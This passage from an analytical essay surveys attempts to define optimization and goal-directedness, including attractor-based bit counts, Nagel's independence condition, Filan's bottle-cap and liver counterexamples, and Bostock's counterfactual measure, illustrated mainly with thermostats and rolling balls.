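One could reply that the extra four bits are real. Suppose a device turns off four switches on the wall every minute. The room and the switches together then go from 256 arrangements to two, so 7 bits is the correct score for the larger system. When the parts of a system don't affect one another, their scores add up.

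This reply works for switches, because someone can turn one on and watch it go off again, but not for variables that exist only on paper. We could exclude those by requiring that an experimenter be able to set every variable. But many physical variables behave the same way. The heater's casing vibrates briefly when the heater starts, draughts die down, and warm patches on the wall even out. If we included all of these, they would contribute far more bits than the thermostat, and the score would mostly measure friction and the spread of heat.

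The commenter also gave a less artificial example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. If the variable has 8 binary digits, the program reduces 256 possible values to one and scores 8 bits. With 64 digits it scores 64 bits, but the second program isn't eight times as hard to write. The commenter wondered whether it would help to consider how many other optimizing systems have the same target set, but didn't develop the idea.

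### Would the simplest description settle the score?

An obvious fix is to choose the simplest state space that still describes the system's behaviour. This would remove the four extra variables, because the temperature follows the same course without them. It also fits how scientists work. *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics* argues that a theorist who models a complex system tries to minimize its degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can vary.

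But how simple a description can be depends on what it has to predict. Predicting the temperature to the nearest degree takes 16 states, and the thermostat scores 3 bits. Predicting only whether the room will be comfortable takes two states, "comfortable" and "uncomfortable". Both lead to "comfortable", so the thermostat scores 1 bit. The two descriptions serve different purposes, so we cannot choose between them by simplicity alone.

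Even two observers who want the same predictions may disagree about which description is simplest. The commenter who proposed the repair suspected this, but hoped that their optimization scores would differ by at most a constant, as happens with Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference never exceeds some constant, however long the string, because a program in one language will run in the other if we put a fixed-length translator in front of it.

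Two observers who each use their simplest program would not in general agree on the score, because the score depends on the number of states, and a short description can specify an enormous number of them. Suppose one observer can declare the range of each number in her programming language, and her simplest program for the room uses 16 temperatures. In another observer's language, every number takes up 64 binary digits unless the programmer adds extra instructions. His simplest program has 2<sup>64</sup> possible temperatures, and given unlimited time its rule brings all of them to 19 or 20 °C. Both programs are short and predict the real room correctly, but the thermostat scores 3 bits under her program and 63 under his.

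The difference between the observers' counts grows with the number of rooms. For ten separate rooms they get 30 and 630 bits, so the difference is 600 bits, up from 60 for one room. The ratio stays at 21, but it depends on the range of possible temperatures. If the temperature can only range from 18 to 21 °C, she counts 1 bit and he still counts 63, so the ratio rises to 63.

We could reasonably tell the second observer to leave out temperatures that a real room cannot have, but that advice relies on knowledge of rooms, not on simplicity. The repair removes the most artificial variables, which may be enough in practice to compare similar systems described in the same way, but it does not give each system a score that doesn't depend on the description.

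### A target that nobody has to choose

Another reader of Flint's essay thought that the most important step is the observer's decision that the final states belong together. On this view, "a finished house" looks like a target because we already regard houses as a natural class, and what looks natural depends on what the observer has seen before. People who think in terms of houses also build more houses, which makes the class seem even more natural to later observers.

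The states and the rule by which they change determine the attractors. This is a strong reason to think that the analyst does not choose the goal.

The definition that John Milnor gave in *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) makes this precise. It starts with the limit set of a trajectory, which contains the states that the trajectory keeps coming back to, or arbitrarily close to, for ever. A closed set of states *A*, meaning one that includes its own boundary, is an attractor if it meets two conditions:

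- The starting states whose limit sets lie inside *A* have a total size greater than zero.
- No smaller closed set inside *A* attracts the same starting states, ignoring differences of size zero.

An attractor is minimal if it contains no smaller attractor. Milnor proved that, under standard conditions, there is exactly one largest attractor, which is the smallest closed set that contains the limit sets of almost all starting states.

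In the room, 19 °C and 20 °C each attract eight of the starting temperatures. Each is a minimal attractor, and the pair {19, 20} is the largest attractor. The set {18, 19, 20} is not an attractor, because removing 18 leaves a set that attracts the same starting temperatures. The target for the 2008 measure could be any of the 65,535 non-empty sets of temperatures, but only {19}, {20} and {19, 20} are attractors under Milnor's definition.

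The analyst may still have to choose among those three. All of them score 3 bits here (8/1 and 16/2 are equal) because the two halves of the room's range are the same size. If the lowest possible temperature were 16 °C, only four starting temperatures would lead to 19 °C, so 19 °C would score 2 bits, while 20 °C would still score 3.

Some systems have no minimal attractor. For example, a perfectly insulated room stays at whatever temperature it starts at. If temperature is treated as continuous, a single temperature has size zero and does not qualify as an attractor, while any set large enough to qualify contains a smaller one that also qualifies. The largest attractor is the whole range of temperatures, which scores 0 bits, a reasonable result for a room that does nothing.

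The choice of measure affects how much optimization there is but usually not what it is directed at, because Milnor's definition uses the measure only to determine which sets have size zero. Two analysts who give the 16 temperatures different weights, all above zero, will find the same attractors but calculate different numbers of bits.

Coarse-graining can make a target less specific, but it cannot create a target where there was none. If an analyst distinguishes only "below 19 °C" from "19 °C or above", the thermostat still brings the room to "19 °C or above", which is true but less informative than {19, 20}. The insulated room will not converge under any fixed grouping, because its temperature never changes and so stays in the same group. Choosing how to group a system's real states therefore gives the analyst much less power than choosing a preference ordering.

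The remaining part of the natural-class objection is about how people find targets. A device that brought every room to either 13 or 24 °C would have an attractor of the same size as the thermostat's, but an observer might not recognize it as a target. Flint also chose several of his targets by eye. Nobody has calculated the attractors of his sealed cube with a tree in it, and the full-grown tree is a target only for a limited time and from certain starting states. Once the time limit and starting states are given, the set of states the cube reaches is fixed too, but Flint supplied both, probably because he was already thinking of trees.

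### Is depending on a frame the same as being circular?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues make a more general argument about agency, which they describe as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They adopt four conditions for agency, largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that checking each condition requires first making a separate choice. They call these four choices a reference frame.

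The first condition is that an agent must have a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might treat as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. With a learning program, we could draw the boundary around the whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. The agent's best policy can depend on which boundary we use.

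An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird that flaps its wings seems to meet this condition, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Kenton and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to find agents in a causal model, but the result depends on which variables the model includes. Abel and colleagues conclude that a system can count as an agent under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another.

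The third premise concerns goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as wanting 20°, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so researchers who infer rewards from behaviour add a further principle, such as a preference for simple reward functions. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system has a meaningful goal depends on this principle, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

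Finally, an agent must adapt. A fixed rule that assigns an action to every input changes its output when the input changes, so we could call it adaptive. We could also say that it isn't, because the rule itself never changes. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we count as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame because it requires all four conditions, each of which depends on a frame. They acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical and that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. The argument is also incomplete, because two conditions could each depend on the frame yet never hold in the same one, and their combination would then fail in every frame. Completing it requires a system that meets all four conditions in one frame and fails at least one in another. Such systems probably exist, so this gap seems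 easy to fill.

The word "arbitrary" is harder to defend. Having to choose a frame doesn't make every frame equally good, and Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they help us predict or explain. The attractor definition also gives their two examples of goals different scores. The rock still scores zero, but if the broken thermostat brings the room to 20° from every starting temperature, it reduces 16 states to one and scores 4 bits, slightly more than a working thermostat. That score doesn't depend on what goal anyone attributes to the device.

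Dependence on the choice of states is a less serious fault than circularity. If we choose a preference ordering to fit the final state, the system gets a high score whatever it does. Fixing the list of temperatures doesn't guarantee a high score, since a room with a thermostat will converge and an insulated one won't. A passenger walking through a train has different speeds relative to the carriage and the track, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. In the same way, "3 bits over 16 equally likely temperatures" and "7 bits with four extra variables that always return to zero" are compatible descriptions of the same room.

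The comparison with physics is limited because physicists know which quantities are the same in every frame, and nobody has shown this for optimization. The target stays the same under more changes of description than the number of bits does, but the satellite example shows that it can change when the analyst changes what belongs to the system. An analyst who chooses the description after seeing the behaviour can still get almost any score, for example by giving the insulated room seven extra variables that always return to zero. To guard against this, the analyst can fix the variables, the measure and the time limit first, then test the system with perturbations that nobody has tried yet.

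## Why a ball in a valley counts as an optimizer, and conditions meant to exclude it

A ball rolling into a valley counts as an optimizing system even if the analyst fixes the variables, the measure and the time limit in advance. *The ground of optimization* explicitly accepts this. The ball reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if somebody moves it or changes its speed on the way. Reshaping it into a cube would keep it from getting there, but every optimizing system has some perturbations it can't survive.

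Counting bits doesn't help exclude the ball. If it can start at any of 16 places and always ends at the lowest one, it scores log₂(16/1) = 4 bits, one more than the thermostat.

A commenter on Flint's essay described an unevenly heated metal bar, which scores even higher. Suppose the bar is insulated and its four quarters share 12 equal units of heat. The units can be divided among the quarters in 455 ways, all of which lead to three units in each quarter. If we count each way as one state, the bar scores log₂ 455, or about 8.8 bits. That is nearly three times the thermostat's score, although the bar only conducts heat.

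Another commenter asked whether putting a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy would turn the galaxy into a system that optimizes for a really big black hole. The answer seems to be yes for the gas, at least, because it loses energy through friction and spirals inwards, and whatever falls in does not come out again. But most stars would orbit the black hole, and a star that someone pushed would take up a new orbit, like the satellite discussed earlier.

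Few people would say that the ball, the bar or the galaxy is trying to achieve something. We can either accept them as weak optimizers or add a condition that excludes them.

### Accepting the ball

A good reason to count the ball as an optimizer is that it does almost the same thing as Flint's square-root program. If a gently sloping valley is filled with honey and its height at position *x* is proportional to (*x*² − 2)², a ball in it has almost no momentum, so it creeps downhill at a speed roughly proportional to the slope. The program changes its estimate by the same rule, in small steps. A ball released at *x* = 1 will stop at about 1.414, the square root of two. Anyone who counts the program as optimizing because of how its estimate changes should therefore count the ball too.

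Flint places the ball at the weak end of a scale, below a ball that has a robot to help it over barriers. But he points out that the robot adds weaknesses. A flipped sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point, which would never happen to a ball alone. Each system therefore withstands some perturbations that the other does not. Physics alone doesn't determine which is more robust. Ranking the system with the robot higher requires us to decide, perhaps sensibly, that barriers in the valley matter more than errors in the code.

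The Dovetail research group also accepts attractors as optimizers in *Defining optimization*, though it considers agents the more interesting class. The group writes on its wiki that most attempts at a definition will count any trajectory that starts in a basin of attraction as optimization. It attributes people's discomfort with this result to their interest in optimization as something unusual, surprising or impressive, which very simple systems with attractors are not.

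*Robust Constraint* calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" and rejects any notion of optimization that includes a ball rolling downhill, unless somebody shows that the notion is useful or has a good theoretical justification. But the replacement it sketches does not clearly exclude the ball. Under that definition, a set of constraints robustly constrains a system if every state compatible with them leads, after a given time, to a state that meets a chosen standard. If the constraint is that the ball is somewhere in the valley and the standard is that it lies at the bottom, the ball qualifies. The analyst also has to supply the standard, which serves as a goal.

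We can consistently count the ball as an optimizer, and we lose little by doing so if we only want a name for systems that converge. But the term "optimizing system" then no longer distinguishes things like the ball from the systems that made people want a definition. Philosophers and engineers were already trying to draw this distinction in the 1940s.

### Purpose as feedback

Cybernetics began partly as an attempt to talk about purpose without appealing to future causes. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classified behaviour by how an object and its surroundings affect each other, leaving aside the object's internal structure.

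Rosenblueth and colleagues first classified behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy it puts out, and passive if the energy comes straight from the input or stays outside the object. Only active behaviour can be purposeful. This step already excludes a rolling ball, which gets its energy from gravity and from whoever lifted it. The thermostat with its heater counts as active, because the temperature reading that turns the heater on does not supply the heat. But the step also excludes a soaring bird, their own example of passive behaviour, even though a bird that soars in search of food surely has a purpose.

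Among purposeful behaviours, they singled out those that use negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal controls what it does next. A torpedo that follows its target works this way, and so does the thermostat, which heats at 16 °C because the room is three degrees too cold and stops when the room reaches 19 °C. People use clocks and guns for purposes, but neither has a purpose of its own, because a clock runs in an orderly way with no final condition to reach and a gun can fire at random.

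Requiring feedback would not by itself exclude a pendulum. The further its bob is from the lowest point, the harder gravity pulls it back along its arc, so we could describe the pendulum as correcting an error. The condition about energy does exclude it, and perhaps so does the idea that a purposeful object receives "signals from the goal", if we deny that a force is a signal.

Feedback explains some goal-directed behavior that never converges. A machine that overcorrects may swing further past its target each time and never settle on it. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. An observer who looked only for convergence would not see that the patient is trying to drink.

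However, measuring an error requires a goal to measure it from. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They concede that this is vague, but defend it by arguing that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who picks up a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, not which muscles to contract. This defence is reasonable for people, but it provides no way to find the goal of an unfamiliar machine.

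The philosopher Israel Scheffler later raised two more problems. Suppose a cat waits at an empty mousehole. If a purpose is a relation to an actual object that sends signals, the cat has no purpose, although it behaves just as it would if a mouse were there. And when there is an object, the behaviour may fit several goals equally well. A cat that catches a mouse could have been aiming to catch it, to get a meal or to reduce the number of mice in the house.

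Flint's definition has versions of both problems. If the kitchen starts without a mouse, it never reaches a state in which the cat has one, so the case of the empty mousehole lies outside the basin. If there is a mouse, the target states include everything that is true once the hunt is over, and the definition doesn't single out the meal as the goal.

Experiments can sometimes separate goals that usually go together. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. An experimenter could use artificial lights to show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, regardless of other factors that usually vary with light. Changing one factor at a time narrows down the possible goals, but it only separates those the experimenter has thought to distinguish.

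### Persistence, plasticity and independent variables

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the best-known account of goal-directed systems in this tradition. He looked for two features in their behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to things that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys adjust how much water they remove and the muscles adjust how much they release.

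These features resemble the wide basin and the recovery from perturbations in Flint's definition, and they admit the same unwanted cases. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many directions and returns if someone nudges it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau uses the term "equilibrium problem" for the problem of finding a condition that excludes systems that merely settle into a steady state.

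According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel argued that physicists can state even classical mechanics in the language of goals by using extremal principles. These principles identify a body's path as the one that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. He therefore did not want to count every steady state as goal-directed, because a concept that applied to nearly all processes would be superfluous.

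Bedau adds that a faulty system would then be assigned the wrong goal. If a badly adjusted thermostat holds the room at 25 °C, the room is persistent and plastic with respect to 25 °C, so that would have to be the goal. Flint could reply that the system does optimize for 25 °C, whatever its makers intended. This seems right as a description of what the system does, but calling the thermostat faulty requires a standard other than its behavior.

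Bedau thinks that people's interest in a steady state is not what makes it a goal. Organisms that nobody has discovered have goals that nobody cares about, and a marble does not gain a goal when somebody cares whether it returns to the bottom of a bowl.

Nagel took his extra condition from Gerd Sommerhoff, who in 1950 described goal-directedness as "directive correlation". Roughly, a response and a change in the environment are directively correlated if a common earlier cause produces both, if together they lead to a certain outcome, and if they would still have matched had that cause been different. For example, a cold night both cools a room and, through the sensor, makes the heater run. On a colder night, the room would have lost more heat and the heater would have run longer, so the room would still have reached 19 °C. The correlation is always relative to an outcome, which the analyst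 has to name.

A marble can look directively correlated too, since a harder push moves it further up the side of the bowl, where the force pulling it back is greater. To exclude it, Nagel required the variables that control the system to be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Okasha calls this requirement somewhat obscure but says it is meant to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law.

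For a pendulum, the relevant variables are how far the bob has swung and the force with which gravity pulls it back. A given pendulum at 10 degrees from the vertical cannot have the restoring force it has at 20 degrees. The variables are not independent, so the requirement excludes the pendulum, as Nagel intended.

The same reasoning also excludes a working thermostat, which turns the heater on at 16 °C and the cooling on at 24 °C. The thermostat can control the temperature only because its response depends on the temperature. Critics made this objection to Nagel, since any well-functioning goal-directed system has to match its response to the disturbance.

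Nagel answered by considering the system without the balance it brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Likewise, if we cut the thermostat's wire, the heater can be on or off at any temperature. For the pendulum, by contrast, a law of nature seems to fix the force.

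Bedau replies that we can take apart a marble and bowl as well. If we shatter the bowl, no force pushes the marble back when we displace it. Cutting a pendulum's string has a similar effect. The marble and the pendulum therefore still meet the revised requirement, which was supposed to exclude them.

Nagel's supporters could still point to a difference between the two cases. Cutting the thermostat's wire leaves a working sensor and heater, which we could reconnect the other way round, while shattering the bowl leaves no part that could respond differently. But this difference is about whether the link between disturbance and response could have been a different one, not about independence. That is close to what Flint calls retargetability.

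Bedau also examines looser readings of the requirement, using a series of odd pendulums. If a goal-directed system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the temperature that stretches the band vary separately. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum but admits one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the water in the blood, not to the other.

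He concludes that the approach fails because it tries to be quantitative, descriptive and free of values. If he is right, no goal-free definition will separate the thermostat from the marble. Five failed conditions do not prove this, but they make a quick repair look unlikely. Okasha raises a different worry, that Nagel and his opponents assumed they already knew which processes are goal-directed and tested their definitions against those verdicts. Someone who doubts the verdict on the marble will not think a definition fails by including it.

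In a recent restatement called field theory, the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock keep persistence and plasticity but place the source of direction outside the object. On their view, a larger field guides a smaller thing inside it, as a spreading chemical guides a bacterium towards food, so there is no need to find a goal inside the bacterium. But gravity is also a field, and the valley surrounds the ball, so field theory seems better suited to explaining why the ball resembles a bacterium than to distinguishing the two.

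### A small change that gives a new target

Flint uses retargetability only to describe optimizing systems, but we could also require that a very small change be enough to give an optimizer a different target set. The ball fails because moving the bottom of a valley takes a lot of digging. The metal bar fails because its temperature evens out whatever small change we make. The black hole also fails, while the thermostat and the robot pass easily.

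This condition can be applied without naming a goal, because it only compares the target sets before and after a change. But some rolling balls still satisfy it. In a marble run, for example, a light gate can send the marble to either a red cup or a blue one. Turning the gate changes the destination, but the marble still just rolls downhill.

Requiring retargetability also counts against systems whose targets are hard to change, such as the tree. A thermostat set at the factory and then sealed in resin controls a room's temperature as well as one with a dial. If engineers protected a robot's goal against every small change, the robot would fail the test even though it reached its goal just as well. Retargetability is therefore better as a sign that a system stores its target separately than as a requirement for optimization.

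### Success in more than one world

The reviewer who objected that Flint's essay neglects learning proposes the formula "agency = optimization + learning", where learning lets an agent succeed in an unfamiliar world. She points out that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, rests on this idea, as does Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence. Without the learning requirement, she argues, even a bubble of altered vacuum spreading through space would count as optimizing for its own expansion.

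A thermostat that learns can control the room's temperature whether its wires are connected correctly or swapped, without being told which. Suppose an electrician has swapped them, so that the command to heat cools the room and vice versa. If the room starts at 17 °C, an ordinary thermostat gives the command to heat, and the room cools to 12 °C. If the room starts at 22 °C, it ends up at 27 °C. A learning thermostat would detect after one step that the temperature had moved the wrong way, swap the commands and bring the room to 19 °C.

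We call the ordinary thermostat's result a failure only because we have kept the goal of a comfortable room, which Flint's definition does not require. In the miswired room, the 16 starting temperatures lead to four final ones: 12 and 27 °C, plus 19 and 20 °C, where the thermostat does nothing. The system therefore scores 2 bits, even though it mostly drives the room to its extremes.

One could try to find the goal by comparing a system's final states across worlds. The learning thermostat ends at 19 or 20 °C under both kinds of wiring, so whatever those final states have in common is a natural candidate for its target. This method needs no ranking in advance, but it does need a class of worlds to test and a description of the final states that applies in all of them.

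Whether the ball succeeds depends on how we describe its target. If the target is a fixed location, such as three metres east of a certain tree, the ball will miss it in most valleys. But the ball reaches the lowest point nearby in every valley, even though it has no information about which valley it is in. So requiring success across many worlds does not by itself exclude the ball. Requiring learning does, because the ball gets no better at rolling downhill with experience. The bar and the black hole don't improve with experience either.

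But the requirement also excludes ordinary thermostats, the square-root program and any chess program that doesn't learn from its games. The reviewer can accept this because she is describing agents, not everything that optimizes, but as a definition of optimization it would leave out some of the clearest examples. Saying that a system has learned also usually means that it does better than before, which requires a standard for "better". The reviewer prefers a utility function to a target set, so her condition reintroduces a goal.

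### Looking inside the system

Daniel Filan, who asked whether a bottle cap is an optimizer, thinks a definition should refer to how a system works internally. He regards agency as a mechanical fact about a system. Ideally, someone could tell whether a program optimizes by reading its source code, without running it. He wants this because a programmer might use reinforcement learning to train a controller and not realize that the controller itself searches for actions that score well by some measure. If that measure only happened to match the reward during training, running the controller elsewhere could be dangerous.

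Filan says he can tell that gradient ascent is an optimization algorithm because each step improves its objective a little. This cannot be the whole condition, because the ball in honey also gets a little lower at every moment. The difference must be that the program calculates the slope from a stored formula, while the ball merely responds to the ground beneath it. Requiring such a calculation would exclude the ball, the metal bar and the black hole, since none of them calculates anything. It would probably also exclude the tree, and perhaps natural selection. If working out the best value counts as well as gradual improvement, it would include the program that solves for a minimum in a single step, which was a problem case for definitions based on convergence.

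The thermostat is a borderline case because it compares a reading with a setting but does not consider alternatives. It would meet a weaker condition suggested by one commenter, that an optimizer needs some awareness of a system's state, at least two ways of acting on that system, and a link between them that tends to increase some objective. A bottle cap would fail this condition because it has no senses and can do only one thing. But the commenter admitted that a bubble rising through water would qualify if we said it had the option of moving in another direction. It is hard to say when a system has an option, since a thermostat at 16 °C can only heat, just as a ball on a slope can only roll down.

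Another commenter argued from such cases that optimizers exist only in the minds of observers. Bubbles in a boiling pot grow, split, merge and move towards lower pressure, much as a bacterium might. He said we don't treat them as agents because we understand the physics and can make more bubbles whenever we like. Filan disagreed, because he can fully understand and reproduce UCB, an algorithm that chooses among options while learning how well each one pays, and it still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm. This is a good reply, since understanding how something works doesn't usually change what it does.

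Biologists had a similar dispute. Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it towards an endpoint, as when a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched. The program exists before the process starts, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. Mayr thought that feedback often makes such a process more precise but is not what makes it goal-directed. Nagel objected that the knee reflex also follows a program, yet does not seem goal-directed. His main complaint was that we cannot see the program, so we must be using something else to judge whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha answers that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. The complaint is even weaker against Filan, since people can inspect source code.

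An internal condition brings a goal back in, but requires the analyst to find it in the mechanism instead of assuming it. If a thermostat stores the number 19, we can read that number before the room's temperature settles. We would then not have to infer the goal from the behaviour whose bits we want to count, which would remove the circularity. In a later review of his own essay, however, Filan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition. The 19 might also be a serial number. To find out whether it is a setting, we have to trace what the circuit does with it, for example by changing it to 22 and working out where the temperature would settle.

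## Comparing what happens with and without the system

An observer who cannot tell how a system works can still remove it and see what changes. If a room gets colder when somebody unplugs the thermostat, the thermostat was evidently helping to keep it warm. Several definitions of optimization rest on this comparison. In the basic form, a system *S* optimizes for a goal *G* if *G* reaches a much higher value than it would if *S* did not exist or if something random replaced it. Daniel Filan, who described this form in order to criticize it, counts Yudkowsky's 2008 definition as one version of it.

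The schema needs a goal to start from, so it doesn't help much in finding one. On a cold day a thermostat warms the room, but it also increases the electricity bill and the wear on the heater, so by this test it optimizes for those too. A commenter on Filan's essay noted that unless we penalize complicated goals, we could only ever describe a thing as maximizing its own exact physical effects, which would bring back the earlier circularity.

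### A bottle cap, a liver and a Go player

Even when somebody supplies the goal, the test can give the wrong answer. Filan's first counterexample is the lid of a water bottle. Without the lid, or with a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill, so the lid passes the test for keeping water in the bottle. Filan thinks it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. He admits that Yudkowsky avoids this problem by not calling something an optimizer if a simpler description fits it, as "a rigid object of a certain shape" fits the lid. But Filan is uneasy about relying on simplicity, because he thinks a program that optimizes imperfectly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its source code, should still count as an optimizer.

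That reply doesn't work for his second counterexample, his own liver, because the liver is complicated. If it stopped working, he would die and his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance, and more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

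One reader tried to save the test by suggesting that passing it may show only that a system is downstream from an optimizer, since an optimizer made the lid and another, natural selection, made the liver. Filan replied that natural selection and the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without them. The reader added a requirement that the system be causally downstream, which excludes the crust. He also suggested that we should call the liver a health optimizer because it affects the bank balance only through health. But a doctor could go one step further back and call it a detoxifier, which is an equally simple description to a doctor, so where to stop along the chain of effects depends on who is describing it.

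Flint's definition avoids both counterexamples because it doesn't compare outcomes with and without the object. The water starts in the bottle, so nothing converges. *The ground of optimization* treats the whole person and their surroundings as the system that moves towards more money. The liver is part of that system, and the definition doesn't attribute optimization to parts separately.

A commenter on Flint's essay proposed a test for what a part contributes. Under this test, an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for the task's target. This is a sensible way to ask what a robot would do in a factory. But because the test compares a world with the object to one without it, the liver example is a problem here too. Adding a liver to a body that lacks one turns a dying person into someone who can earn a living, so the test implies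 that the liver solves the task of making money.

Another reader suggested looking at the range of conditions in which a thing succeeds. A superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms would stay on the bottle whatever people did to remove it, while an ordinary cap comes off with a twist. This seems right, but someone asked how to count and weight the conditions, since it is easy to think of tasks at which a boulder outperforms a person in most realistic conditions.

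The lid and the liver pass the test without being optimizers. Filan (2024), in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes an optimizer that fails it. He adapts a kind of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wanted to refute the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In one version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible, because the chip never did anything.

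Filan then imagines himself playing the board game Go fairly well, picturing the results of various moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. Shin Jinseo, one of the best players in the world, is standing behind him without his knowledge and will take over if Filan plays terribly, dies or vanishes. Removing Filan or scrambling his atoms would therefore make his side more likely to win. According to the test, he is not optimizing for a win and might even be optimizing for a loss.

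One reply accepts part of this verdict. If Filan wants his side to win by whatever means, he is making a mistake by not giving up his seat. But if he wants to win by himself, or to have fun, he may be doing very well. The reply admits that we could keep adjusting the goal until any behaviour looks perfect, and proposes allowing only simple goals to prevent this.

That still treats ignorance as bad optimization, as the same reply acknowledges. It describes a woman who has lived all her life in a room with one button. She loves paintings and presses the button often, because people outside have given her excellent evidence that it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. If we compared the worlds with and without her, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To get the right answer, we would have to consider all the worlds she might be in, given her evidence,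 and weight them by their probability. If we used our own probabilities, anyone who starts from different ones would look foolish to us, but to use hers we would first have to find out what they are.

Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the Go game correctly, though perhaps only when the opponent is weaker. The game moves towards a win for Filan's side from many positions and after many kinds of interference. But this is true of the whole system, which includes Shin, and would still be true if Filan slept through the game. Flint's definition gets the case right partly because it doesn't specify which of the two players is responsible.

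### Letting the thermostat react, then holding it still

In LessWrong posts from 2022 and 2023, J Bostock looked for a comparison that does not require defining what it means for an optimizer to be absent. Bostock thought that nonexistence and "null" actions were usually poorly defined, and that different choices of null action would give different answers. Bostock also wanted the definition to work for a single action, in a deterministic universe, and without a universal clock.

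The version that Bostock settled on describes the world as a causal network, in which each variable depends on certain earlier ones. It then goes through these steps:

1. Split the network into a part *A*, the suspected optimizer, and a part *B*, everything else.
2. Record the actual course of events.
3. Change one early variable in *B* very slightly, let everything respond, and note how far a chosen later variable moves from its actual value.
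4. Make the same change again, but hold every variable in *A* at the value it had in the actual course of events. Note how far the later variable moves this time.
5. Divide the first movement by the second and take minus the logarithm of the ratio.

If *A* reduces the effect of the change to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, the score is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Bostock uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. The score is zero if *A*'s reaction makes no difference, and negative if it amplifies the change.

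Bostock's first example is a thermostat that aims for 25 °C in a room at 35 °C. At each step, the thermostat records how far above 25 °C the room was one step earlier, and the room cools by a hundredth of the thermostat's previous reading. Suppose the room starts a thousandth of a degree warmer. If the thermostat cools the room exactly as it did before, that difference never changes. If the thermostat responds to the extra warmth, the difference shrinks by about 1% per step. After 100 steps, about 37% of the difference remains, which gives a score of 1.45 bits. After 1,000 steps, the score is about 14.6 bits.

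Doubling the thermostat's strength, so that the room cools by a fiftieth of the reading, almost exactly doubles the score after 1,000 steps, to about 29.7 bits. The score stayed the same when Bostock added very large, regular temperature swings from outside. As Bostock suspected, both results depend heavily on the simplicity of the equations, in which every effect is proportional to its cause.

This measure needs much less information about the goal than Filan's schema does. The analyst has to say which later variable to look at, here the temperature, but not which temperatures are good. The 25 °C figure comes in only through the thermostat's behaviour. The score is also zero for the bottle cap, because a cap doesn't react to anything, so holding it still changes nothing.

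The measure works less well on a more realistic thermostat. Real heaters have limited power, so Bostock's second model heats or cools the room at a constant rate of one degree per unit of time, easing off only between 24 and 26 °C, near the 25 °C target. If one room starts at 15 °C and another starts a thousandth of a degree warmer, both get full heating, and the difference between them stays the same as they warm up. The measure is therefore zero, indicating no optimization, while the heater runs at full power, and it rises only once the room gets close to its target.

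The 16-temperature room behaves the same way if we use a change of one whole degree. Rooms that start at 14 and 15 °C are still one degree apart after three steps, so the score is zero. After five steps, both are at 19 °C. If the thermostat had given the warmer room the same heating as the cooler one, the warmer room would have reached 20 °C, so the ratio is 0/1 and the score is infinite.

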